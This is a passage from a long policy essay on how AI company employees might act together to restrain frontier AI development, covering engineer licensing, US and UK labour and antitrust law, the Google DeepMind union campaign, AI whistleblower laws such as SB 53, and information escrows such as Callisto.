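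A professional body for AI engineers might face similar pressure. Many of its members would work for companies that want military contracts, and its leaders would want officials to consult them. If these members and leaders wrote the professional code, they might well include an exception for lawful orders. That would remove an engineer's best grounds for refusing work when the government was the customer.

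### Who would write the exam?

The ACM's old objection is stronger for frontier AI. Nobody knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe, so no exam could test whether a candidate can do it. The methods also change so quickly that an exam question written this year could be out of date before anyone answers it. An engineer's seal might therefore give the public false confidence.

Supporters can reply that an examiner can recognise some kinds of carelessness without knowing how to guarantee safety. Doctors had licences long before they could cure most diseases. An exam could cover how to test for dangerous abilities, how a model might behave differently when it detects a test, and what a safety report must include. The rules could require the signer to certify that specific checks were done, and forbid any claim that the model was safe.

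Licensing might also favour the largest companies. When senators discussed licences for AI products with Sam Altman at a 2023 hearing, *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, objected that the cost of compliance would hinder competition. Licensing people carries a further risk, because a board drawn mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could design the exam around those companies' methods or discipline a critic more readily than an executive. Antitrust law would also limit what a self-governing profession could require. A state could reduce the companies' influence by appointing most of the board from outside them, though few people have enough knowledge and no connection to any of them.

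Training requirements would keep some good people out. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers opposed a plan to require 30 more academic credits for a PE licence, saying there was no evidence that the extra year would improve public safety, according to Newswise. Many AI researchers studied mathematics or physics, and some have no degree, so companies would lose some of their best safety researchers if everyone who trains a model needed an accredited engineering degree. This is a good argument against licensing the whole workforce, but a much weaker one against licensing the few people who approve the most dangerous steps.

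Companies could also avoid the rules by training models abroad. A bridge has to meet the rules where it stands, but an American company can train a model in another country and let its American staff use it over the internet. Lawmakers could respond by requiring a licensed engineer's signature for any model that a company sells or uses in the United States, even if it trained the model abroad. That would work fairly well for companies that need American customers. It wouldn't stop a foreign company that sold only in other countries, and engineers would have less reason to refuse work if they thought a foreign rival would soon do it anyway.

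The hardest problem is the government's power to exempt its own programmes. A legislature that creates a licence can also declare that military AI isn't engineering, much as North Carolina declared that executions aren't medicine. Supporters can't remove this power, but they can make it more awkward to use. The North Carolina board held up executions for months before a judge blocked its policy, and California couldn't replace the two anaesthesiologists in time. Engineers could also form a private certifying body with its own rules. Employers would have to value its certificate as hospitals value the anaesthesiologists' certificate, for example because insurers or large customers insisted on it. An agency that hired its own staff could ignore the certificate, although its staff might want to keep theirs in case they later worked elsewhere.

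### The least that would work

A workable scheme would license a small group of people to approve or block a few important steps. It could require a signature before a company started a training run above a certain size, let a new model do AI research inside the company, or released the model. If five frontier companies each had 20 licensed signers, there would be 100 in total. An organiser who wanted them to hold back together would have far fewer people to persuade than one who needed thousands of employees, and everyone would know who the signers were.

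The law would have to require a signature for those steps and allow no industrial exemption for company employees. Otherwise companies could leave the work to unlicensed staff, and the licence would fail as the software exam did.

Signers would also need rules as specific as the AMA's list. A rule like "Do not endanger the public" would leave each signer to judge the risk of AI alone. A better rule would forbid signing if the company had skipped a required test, withheld results from an outside evaluator or exceeded a published limit on a dangerous ability. Those limits would need regular revision, but a signer could usually tell whether the company had stayed within them.

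To stop the company from simply finding someone else to sign, the rules would require it to record every refusal and send the reasons to the board, and nobody else could sign until the board had ruled. The company could be fined for dismissing or demoting the person who refused. Without these protections, managers could give the licences to loyal staff and replace anyone who caused trouble. The company might still choose agreeable people at the start, so the board should have the power to reject candidates and approve any removal.

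An AI board would need its own investigators and should accept complaints from staff and outsiders, so that it wouldn't depend on companies for its cases as the Dutch disciplinary committee depended on banks. It should also be able to fine the company and the executives who pressed for a signature, so that the signer wouldn't take all the blame.

The law would have to say whether it covers work for the armed forces and intelligence agencies. If it does, some investigators would need security clearances, because the Guantánamo cases show how easily secrecy can protect people from a professional board. If it doesn't, the exemption should be public and name the official who approves the work in the signer's place. Engineers would then know before taking the job that the licence wouldn't protect them.

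## What may AI employees lawfully do together?

A licence that let engineers refuse dangerous work would need new legislation, but labour law already protects many employees who act together. Legislators wrote it mainly to help people improve their own jobs, so it is poorly suited to researchers who refuse to train a model because they want to protect the public.

### Joint action in the United States

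The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers. Section 7 gives employees the right to organise, to bargain through a union and to take other joint action for their "mutual aid or protection". Such action over working conditions is called protected concerted activity. Firing someone for it is an unfair labour practice, and the National Labor Relations Board can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay.

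Employees don't need a union to act together lawfully. On a very cold day in 1959, seven machinists walked out of an unheated workshop in Baltimore, and their employer, Washington Aluminum, fired them. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for the machinists and held that it didn't matter whether walking out had been reasonable.

Researchers who jointly refused to train a model would clearly be acting in concert, but they would find it harder to show that they were acting for mutual aid or protection, which broadly means helping employees as employees. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) the Supreme Court let workers hand out a newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law, but added that some causes are too remote from people's jobs to count. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004) the Board decided that the Act didn't protect two nursing home employees who had phoned a state hotline about excessive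 heat, because they had called for the residents' sake and not their own. Engineers who refuse to train a model because it might help someone make a bioweapon are in a similar position.

Employees could strengthen their case by connecting the refusal to their own jobs. For example, they could ask the company not to discipline anyone who declines a project, or complain that managers expect them to approve safety tests they haven't had time to run. They could also argue that a model that might kill everyone endangers them too. Nobody seems to have tested that argument, and a judge might well reply that it would turn almost any political cause into a workplace dispute.

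Staff also risk dismissal if they criticise a model in public. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a dispute with their station, handed out leaflets attacking its programmes. The leaflets didn't mention the dispute, so the Court treated them as disloyalty. An engineer who calls the company's model dangerous would be safer explaining how the complaint relates to a demand about working conditions.

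### Supervisors and managers

The Act doesn't protect supervisors, so a company can usually fire one for joining a walkout. A supervisor is anyone, whatever their job title, who uses their own judgement on the employer's behalf to do things like hire, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. Courts also exclude managerial employees, who make or carry out company policy with real discretion. In 1980 the Supreme Court put the full-time professors of Yeshiva University in this group because they largely controlled its courses, grading and admissions standards.

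An engineer who writes code for a training run is an employee, even if highly paid. A team leader who decides who works on the run, and is accountable for their performance, is probably a supervisor. The law is less clear about a senior researcher who has no staff but helps decide what the next model will be. The company could compare that person to the professors, and the researcher could reply that executives make the real decision.

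This gives the least legal protection to the people whose signatures would most worry a company. When OpenAI's senior managers threatened to leave in 2023, Microsoft's job offer probably protected them far more than labour law did.

### Walking out or refusing one task

Researchers might prefer to refuse one training run and carry on with their other work, but American law protects this less than a walkout. The Board and the courts generally treat it as a partial strike, in which employees are still paid while choosing which orders to follow, and the employer may dismiss them for it. Under the May 2026 pledge plan, signers who came to work but refused everything except safety projects would probably have less legal protection than colleagues who stopped work completely.

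People who walk out completely can still lose their places. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court said that an employer may hire replacements for strikers and keep them after the strike ends. This applies to economic strikes, which include most strikes over pay and conditions. A replaced striker remains an employee and has a claim on the next suitable vacancy, but might wait years for one. The rule threatens 300 pretraining engineers less than it does most workers, because a frontier AI company would struggle to replace that many in a month. It would be a bigger threat to 20 people with common skills.

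Strikers have stronger rights if they are protesting, at least in part, against an unfair labour practice. When they offer unconditionally to return, the company must take them back, even if it has to dismiss their replacements. Building a dangerous model isn't an unfair labour practice, but punishing people for organising against it might be. Suppose a company fires an engineer for collecting signatures on a pledge, and 200 colleagues walk out in protest. If the firing was illegal, the company could replace the 200 only temporarily. They would be taking a risk, because the Board might decide long afterwards that the firing was legal, in which case the company could have replaced them permanently.

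Under section 502 of a related law from 1947, people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions at their workplace aren't on strike. The Supreme Court requires objective evidence of the danger. The section could help laboratory staff whose employer told them to handle a pathogen without protective equipment. But an AI engineer would have trouble showing that a model made the office more dangerous than anywhere else.

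| What staff do | Likely position under US labour law |
|---|---|
| Walk out to demand that nobody be punished for declining a project | Protected, but the company may replace them permanently |
| Walk out because the company illegally fired an organiser | Protected, and the company must take them back |
| Walk out only because a model might harm the public | Unsettled |
| Stay at work but refuse to train one model | Probably unprotected |
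| Join a walkout while supervising others | Usually unprotected |

Even a clear right can be slow to enforce. The law professor Kate Andrias writes in *The Tech Workers Building A.I. are Scared of It, Too* (2026) that American employers can delay recognising a union for months or years, and that the penalties for illegally firing organisers are nearly nonexistent. The Board can award lost pay but normally subtracts what the person earned elsewhere. If an engineer on $500,000 a year found an equally well-paid job after three months, the company would owe about $125,000 plus any lost shares, an amount it could easily afford to pay to get rid of an effective organiser.

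### What an American union could bargain over

If most employees in a group choose a union, the company must negotiate with it in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". The company doesn't have to agree to anything. It may refuse to discuss other subjects, and the union may not delay a contract to make the company discuss them.

Under Supreme Court rulings, employers don't have to bargain with unions over many business decisions. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its employees there. The Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on staff but not over the decision itself.

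By the same reasoning, an AI company could probably refuse to bargain over whether to train a model. It would have a harder time refusing to bargain over how it assigns people to the project, or whether it may discipline someone who declines, because these are ordinary questions about working conditions. The law is unsettled on demands that fall between the two. For example, a demand that no employee should have to work on models above a certain size concerns assignments, but if everyone used the right, the company would have to stop building such models.

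Andrias points out that employers also have no legal duty to bargain with anyone but their own employees. A contract at OpenAI would not restrain Anthropic, and it might not even cover the contractors and data workers who contribute to OpenAI's models.

American AI staff are far from winning such a contract. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) cites official figures showing that 3.7 percent of workers in computer and mathematical occupations belong to unions. Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. Google's parent company, Alphabet, doesn't recognise the union for bargaining, although the union has negotiated agreements for some of Google's contractors, according to *Google DeepMind Unionization Talks Are Off to a Rocky Start* (Khalili, 2026).

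### Antitrust law and pledges between companies

Staff who want several companies to slow down also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts once used it against strikes. Congress responded with exemptions for labour in 1914 and 1932. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a union is exempt if it acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

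Professionals who aren't acting as employees have no such exemption, even if they have a good cause. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics rule against members discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978, holding that a profession can't defend an agreement not to compete by arguing that competition itself is bad for the public.

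The Superior Court Trial Lawyers case is even closer to a conditional pledge. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended people too poor to pay, signed a promise to stop taking new cases unless the city substantially raised their fees. Most kept it, and within about two weeks the city agreed to raise the fees. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the lawyers had illegally fixed prices, although better fees might have helped their clients too. The lawyers were self-employed, so they couldn't rely on the labour exemption.

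Staff at AI companies are in a much better position than the lawyers or the engineers because they are employees. Suppose 500 people at OpenAI and 500 at Anthropic promise to stop training models for two months if enough others sign. They would have a good claim to the exemption if they also sought something for themselves, such as a right to refuse the work, and a weaker one if they wanted only to slow AI. A company could still say that they had agreed to restrict competition, even though they wouldn't be asking for higher prices, as the trial lawyers did.

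Two cases from 1982 suggest how courts might treat a strike with a political aim. Both arose after dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo in protest at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the first, the Supreme Court held that the 1932 law limiting judges' power to order strikers back to work still applied, despite the dockworkers' political motive. In the second, it held that their union had run an illegal secondary boycott, because the action hurt an importer that had no dispute with the union. A union at Anthropic would therefore take a serious legal risk if it stopped work to pressure OpenAI. Each workforce would be safer making demands of its own employer.

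If the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the staff pledge, a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors to produce less, and staff who had joined with them might lose their own exemption. The 1978 ruling would make it hard to argue that competition in AI is too dangerous to allow. The companies could probably cooperate more freely on how to test a model than on when to stop training one, though no court seems to have decided how antitrust law applies to a joint pause for safety. An organiser should keep the staff pledge separate and leave executives off it.

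Executives have other lawful options. Rivals may jointly ask the government for a law, even one that limits competition, and *Pacing the Frontier* made such a request. A company may also pause alone, as Geoffrey Irving suggests, and invite others to follow. Scott Alexander would like the most safety-minded companies to negotiate a pause among themselves if governments won't act. The companies would probably want Congress or the antitrust authorities to approve it first.

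Collective bargaining is a narrower route. Several employers may negotiate with a union as a group, as the Hollywood studios do, and in *Brown v. Pro Football* (1996) the Supreme Court gave such bargaining considerable protection from antitrust law. AI companies could probably agree with a union that none of them would punish staff for refusing certain work. But if they used the contract as cover for a deal on how many models to release, they would lose their antitrust protection.

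### The union at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have come closest to winning recognition for a union at a frontier AI company. Their campaign began in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In April or early May 2026, Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind voted by 98 percent to seek recognition. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, notes that the staff as a whole had not voted. We don't know how many members took part, so the 98 percent could represent a small group of activists or much of the office.

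The members wanted Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body, a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds, and joint recognition of the unions CWU and Unite.

DeepMind refused on May 19 but agreed to talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service (CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026). Reuters reported that this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which both sides could agree to extend.

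No senior executive came to the first meeting, on July 1. An employee read out a letter accusing Google of closing or restricting internal chat groups and preventing staff from replying to company-wide messages about the union. John Chadfield of the CWU called the meeting "a time-wasting exercise", according to Khalili. DeepMind said that the right people had attended and that the parties first had to define which staff the unions wanted to represent.

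On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. The application covers about 1,000 people in product-focused roles, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). On December 1 Steinhorn put the number at 1,200 and wrote that the staff would vote soon, but gave no date.

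The CAC may first have to decide who can vote. For the Wikimedia Foundation's UK staff, it scheduled an October 29 hearing on that question alone, with a decision due by November 20 (Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration*, 2026). A company can gain from disputing who votes even if this doesn't delay the ballot, because adding departments with few union supporters makes the ballot harder for the union to win.

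### How a UK union wins recognition

A union applying to the CAC must normally show that at least 10 percent of the bargaining unit (the group it wants to represent) are members. If most of the unit are members, the CAC can grant recognition without a ballot, though it may still order one.

To win a ballot, a union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 percent of everyone in the unit. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed the 40 percent rule. If only 500 of DeepMind's 1,200 London staff voted, the union would now need 251 votes instead of 480. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the staff will vote, perhaps because a union that won with 251 supporters would have little power to threaten a strike.

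Another change in the law gives unions a right to enter workplaces. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including King's Cross in London. Face-to-face recruitment could help organisers whose colleagues are afraid to discuss the union on the company's chat system.

Winning the ballot wouldn't oblige Google to negotiate about weapons. DeepMind's spokesperson said the unions had asked to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026), and Steinhorn reports that the company now argues staff can't bargain over which contracts or technologies they work on. The company is largely right about recognition ordered by the CAC, which requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays unless both sides agree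 to add other subjects. The unions would have had more to gain from a voluntary agreement, which could have covered an ethics body from the start.

Union recognition could still help indirectly. Union representatives would meet managers regularly and have legal protection while doing their union work. A company that wanted a quick deal on pay might also offer concessions on ethics to get one.

### Strikes over what the company builds

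UK unions can call a strike whether or not the employer recognises them. The dispute must be mainly about matters such as terms of employment, duties or discipline, and the union must hold a ballot and give the employer notice. The "research strikes" that DeepMind staff have threatened would be secret, so they couldn't meet the notice rule. Without union backing and a proper ballot, staff who took part could lose most of their protection against dismissal.

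Staff might be able to strike lawfully over an ethical concern by demanding a related change to their terms of employment. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal decided in *BBC v Hearn* that this wasn't a trade dispute, because the union hadn't asked for any change in its members' terms of employment. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have been one if the union had demanded a contract clause letting members refuse to work on broadcasts to South Africa.

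DeepMind staff are asking for almost exactly that, so a strike for a right to refuse military projects would be easier to defend than a strike to make Google cancel its Pentagon contract. But in a 1982 shipping case, a House of Lords judge warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a new clause. The staff would need to show that they wanted the right for its own sake and would end the strike if they got it.

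### A contractual right to refuse projects

A contractual right to refuse would make researchers less afraid of acting alone. If it protected their pay and jobs, raising the payoff for refusing alone in the assurance game from 0 to 2.5, each would need only about a 33 percent chance that the other would refuse too, rather than 75 percent, to make refusing worthwhile. A researcher who refused alone would still lose something, because managers can pass a person over for promotion without giving the real reason.

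American law would add some protection once a union had won such a clause. In *NLRB v. City Disposal Systems* (1984), a driver refused to take out a truck because he believed its brakes were faulty. His union's contract let drivers refuse unsafe vehicles. The Supreme Court held that a lone employee who honestly and reasonably relies on a right in a union contract is engaged in concerted activity. AI engineers with a similar clause in their union contract could refuse alone and still have the protection the law gives to group action.

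The clause would have to define what counts as taking part. The Abortion Act 1967 lets British medical staff refuse to participate in abortions. Two senior midwives in Glasgow argued that this right covered supervising and supporting the colleagues who carried them out. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court disagreed and limited the right to people directly involved in the treatment. If an AI contract used the same wording, an engineer who fine-tuned a model for choosing military targets could probably refuse, but someone who maintained the chips it ran on or filtered data for the underlying general model probably couldn't.

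The problem is harder for staff worried about general capabilities than for staff worried about weapons. A military contract is a separate project that managers can give to other people. Pretraining contributes to everything the company sells, so a pretraining engineer who objected to more powerful models would have to change jobs. The clause could give that engineer the right to transfer at the same pay, with their shares still vesting. It should also name someone outside the company to settle disputes, and let staff refuse without having to prove their fears correct.

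Granting staff the right to refuse military work would disrupt Google little if only a few people used it. If 10 of DeepMind's 1,200 London staff opted out, managers could replace them on the project within days, and opting out would mainly affect those 10 people's consciences. If 400 opted out, the company might have to give up the contract. Staff would therefore need a way to learn how many others intended to use the right. A union could collect that information confidentially, as the organiser of a conditional pledge would.

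### Would a union want restraint?

AI staff have unusual bargaining power, but some of it may be fading. Andrias argues that engineers who build generative AI are expensive to hire and train and hard to replace, so they have more power than they may realise. Steinhorn reports that losing researchers is a major worry for DeepMind's human resources team. But in Blanc's *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (2026), the organiser JS Tan says that technology companies have become more hostile to their workers since about 2022, when rising interest rates made them less willing to spend on salaries and perks. Both can be true, since a shortage of top AI researchers doesn't help a Google employee whose skills are common.

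Both sceptics of organising and people considering a walkout worry about unvested shares. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* struggled to imagine a large fraction of staff giving up their shares, and noted that people who resign lose all their bargaining power with the company. A strike avoids part of this problem, because strikers remain employees and can keep making demands. They would lose pay during the strike but wouldn't automatically forfeit their shares.

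A union might also want something other than restraint. One commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubted that workers would care as much about safety as management does. A commenter on *Unions for AI safety?* observed that workers often act over dangers to themselves but much less often over harms, such as carbon pollution, that don't directly affect their work. The same commenter feared that companies would start to reject safety-minded applicants, and that such people would gather at one company, leaving fewer at the others.

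These are reasonable worries. Staff who own shares gain when the company grows, and a union has to win votes from people who like their work. American construction unions backed the Keystone XL oil pipeline because it would have created jobs for their members. A union at OpenAI might spend its first year negotiating over share sales. The DeepMind campaign shows that a union can organise around ethics, but its members object to particular customers and uses, and Google could grant everything they have asked for and still train more powerful models. One member told Steinhorn that American staff seem more concerned about AI's threat to humanity and that this might be enough to start a union there.

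Builders in Sydney went further than any AI workforce has. Between 1971 and 1974 the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation refused to work on more than 40 developments that would have destroyed parkland, old buildings or working-class homes. Local residents usually had to ask for a ban and show public support, which partly answered the objection that builders had no right to decide such things alone. The bans worked because the union controlled much of the labour that developers needed. They lasted until the union's national leaders, who opposed the branch, took it over, but several of the places the builders protected are still standing.

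The builders gave up particular projects but still had work in the rest of the industry, which would be much harder for AI staff who wanted to stop all frontier training. Lovely expects AI workers to influence whether their bosses sign a Pentagon contract, but not to get companies to stop trying to automate most human work.

Staff may have the most room to act together on automation, because it also threatens their jobs. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were worried mainly about AI that does AI research, which could also replace them. A union could demand that the company keep human researchers in charge of each training run and negotiate before handing their work to a model. Hollywood's writers and actors have used strikes to win limits on how studios use AI. In the United States, an AI company would struggle to argue that replacing its employees was unrelated to their conditions of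 employment, though it might still argue that it had to bargain only over the effects. Researchers who made this demand wouldn't have to prove that the models were dangerous, and colleagues who cared only about keeping their jobs could vote for it too.

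## Which channels let staff raise concerns together?

A union can campaign openly for human control of training runs, but an engineer who has seen a safety test fail may need to report it anonymously. Lawmakers have begun to protect such reports at AI companies, though nearly all of these laws are designed for one person acting alone. The tools that would let several people pool what they know come from universities and airlines.

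### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has done something illegal. California's general law, for example, protects reports of suspected violations but not reports of a serious danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Few rules limit what a company may train, so an engineer who thinks the company is training a model it won't be able to control usually has no offence to report.

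Thirteen current and former AI company employees made this complaint in June 2024. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements let them take their concerns only to the companies that might be ignoring them. Eleven of the signers had worked at OpenAI or still did, TIME reported, and six stayed anonymous. They asked companies to accept four principles:

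1. The company won't use contracts to stop people criticising it over risks, or take away financial benefits they have already earned.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It won't retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

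The fourth is the most demanding for a company. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous route existed, staff should try it first, but they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then.

Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, complained in *The Open Letter* that the signers had written about their contracts when they should have described the dangers. He asked what such talented people had to lose. Staff at OpenAI often stood to lose most of their savings.

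No frontier company seems to have adopted all four principles. Stars and Stripes quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that "rigorous debate is crucial". In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in its safety policy not to use contracts in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. California has since required the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel, which is part of the second principle. But reports made through that channel go to the company's own officers and directors, and the signers also wanted a channel to people outside the company.

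### Promises never to criticise

A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids someone from criticising a company. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign one that lasted for life, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, refused, and expected to lose shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. Within days OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would release former staff from the clause.

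The agreement kept former staff afraid. It also forbade people to mention that it existed, which made it harder for former staff to learn who else had objected.

At Google DeepMind, the clause was in the employment contract. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, worked on using AI to save electricity and wanted colleagues to discuss Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss it at a meeting. According to Liguori, links she posted to news articles disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide". She resigned on October 20, 2026, ignored the clause and, Steinhorn reports, made her contract public. She had always been ready for Google to fire her, but told Breese that a lawsuit was a different kind of risk.

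Her colleagues then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One employee thought that even an unenforceable clause served "to basically intimidate people" (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). In early November an executive told UK staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who had left. Google also dropped the restriction on former staff from new contracts but didn't change existing ones (International Business Times UK, *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, 2026).

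Staff wanted Google to delete the clause from the old contracts too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and by December 1 the company was looking at ways to do so. They had good reason to insist, because Google had dropped its published promise on weapons in less than seven years and could drop an executive's assurance even more easily.

British law already cancels any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure. The protection covers dangers to health or safety, even legal ones. But the law protects information more than opinions, and sets stricter conditions for going to the public than for telling an employer or regulator. A researcher who told a journalist that DeepMind was reckless might not meet those conditions. The clause could therefore still discourage most ordinary criticism, which is how colleagues usually find out that they agree.

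### Four sets of protections compared

| Law | Who it protects | Which concerns count | Who may receive the report | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | All employees for legal violations, but only some safety staff for dangers that break no law | Violations of law, and certain catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court order, legal fees |
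| New York's Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors, and public bodies after an attempt to tell the employer | Lawsuit for reinstatement, lost pay and damages |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and people who help them | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Each country sets its own, but the employer must justify its treatment of the person |
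| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees, former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security lapses, and failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers | Managers, federal agencies and Congress | Complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit for reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 lets some staff report a danger that breaks no law, but only if the danger is a catastrophic risk. According to the definitions on FindLaw, such a risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also involve a model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this excludes a danger to 49 people and a huge cyberattack directed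 by a person.

Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents have this extra protection. A court could read that to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. A pretraining engineer who noticed a problem might have no protection unless the company had also broken the law. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that early drafts also covered contractors. The final text doesn't mention them, although Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that a good lawyer might get some of them covered.

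The law is stronger once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway (FindLaw). The employee can also ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether allowing it would frighten others. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is less than 0.002 percent of a year's revenue for a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with revenue above $500 million, so most of the deterrence would have to come from damages in private lawsuits.

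Large developers must also give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through the anonymous channel, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Nothing explicitly forbids a developer from working out who wrote them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives staff no such protection. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says a March 2026 amendment removed it, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says legislators had already cut it from the bill. Anyone will be able to report a critical safety incident to a new state office, but under the text published by the New York State Senate, the office must review companies' reports and may review the public's.

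The state's older Labor Law 740 is more useful, and the RAISE Act leaves it in place. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and it covers former employees and independent contractors, according to the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740*. It also protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a dangerous practice (Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law* (2025)). That comes closer to a right to refuse than anything in SB 53. An engineer would only have to prove that they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific, not that it was real. But most frontier AI staff work in California or London, so few could rely on a New York law.

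EU law partly solves the problem of dangers that break no law. The AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer who sees their company skip this work can report it as a breach of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered such reports since August 2026. If the authorities don't act within a set time, usually three months, or if the danger is imminent, the person may go to the public. DeepMind's London staff can't rely on the directive for their British jobs, because the UK has left the EU.

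Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people throughout the United States who report dangers that break no law. They wouldn't have to be safety staff, and the danger wouldn't have to meet a threshold of 50 deaths. Congress doesn't seem to have passed it.

### What the law offers a group

None of these laws gives people who report together a stronger claim than each would have alone. The EU directive comes closest, since it also protects people who help a whistleblower and colleagues who might face retaliation for their connection to one.

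Looking for allies can itself be risky. Under SB 53, an engineer who asks a colleague whether anyone else has seen a problem isn't clearly making a protected report, because the colleague may have no authority to investigate it. A British case may test a similar question. A DeepMind engineer questioned Google's work for Israel on internal forums, by email and with flyers, and helped to organise a petition (Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026)). He argues that emailing and leafleting colleagues was itself whistleblowing. Google disputes his account and concluded that he had resigned, which he denies, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK AI engineer files legal claim against Google for alleged dismissal*. In the United States, conversations between colleagues might count as protected concerted activity if they concerned working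 conditions.

American securities law is unusual in explicitly covering groups of whistleblowers. It defines a whistleblower as one person or "2 or more individuals acting jointly". If their information leads to more than $1 million in penalties, they receive between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties. AI staff could use this law if, for example, their company had misled investors about a failed safety test, but not merely because a model was dangerous.

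An official can dismiss one person as disgruntled or mistaken much more easily than five people in different jobs who jointly report the same problem, but those five have to find one another first.

### How an information escrow works

An information escrow holds a person's report in confidence and releases it only when enough matching reports arrive. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012), largely with sexual harassment in mind. The first person to accuse someone powerful faces disbelief and retaliation, while the second and third are much safer, so each victim has a reason to wait for another to go first. With an escrow, each can leave a sealed accusation with an intermediary, and nobody has to go first. A walkout pledge would use the same principle if its organiser kept signatures confidential until enough people had signed.

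Callisto, a non-profit, built such a system for American college students and launched it in 2015. In the early version a student could choose to send a report to the college only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto's later design works in roughly these steps:

1. The survivor enters something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or social media account.
2. The survivor's own device encrypts the entry, so Callisto's staff can't read it.
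3. The system compares a scrambled code made from the identifier with the codes from other entries.
4. If two codes match, the system lets a legal counsellor unlock both survivors' contact details.
5. The counsellor talks to each survivor separately, and each decides whether to meet the other, go to the police or do nothing.

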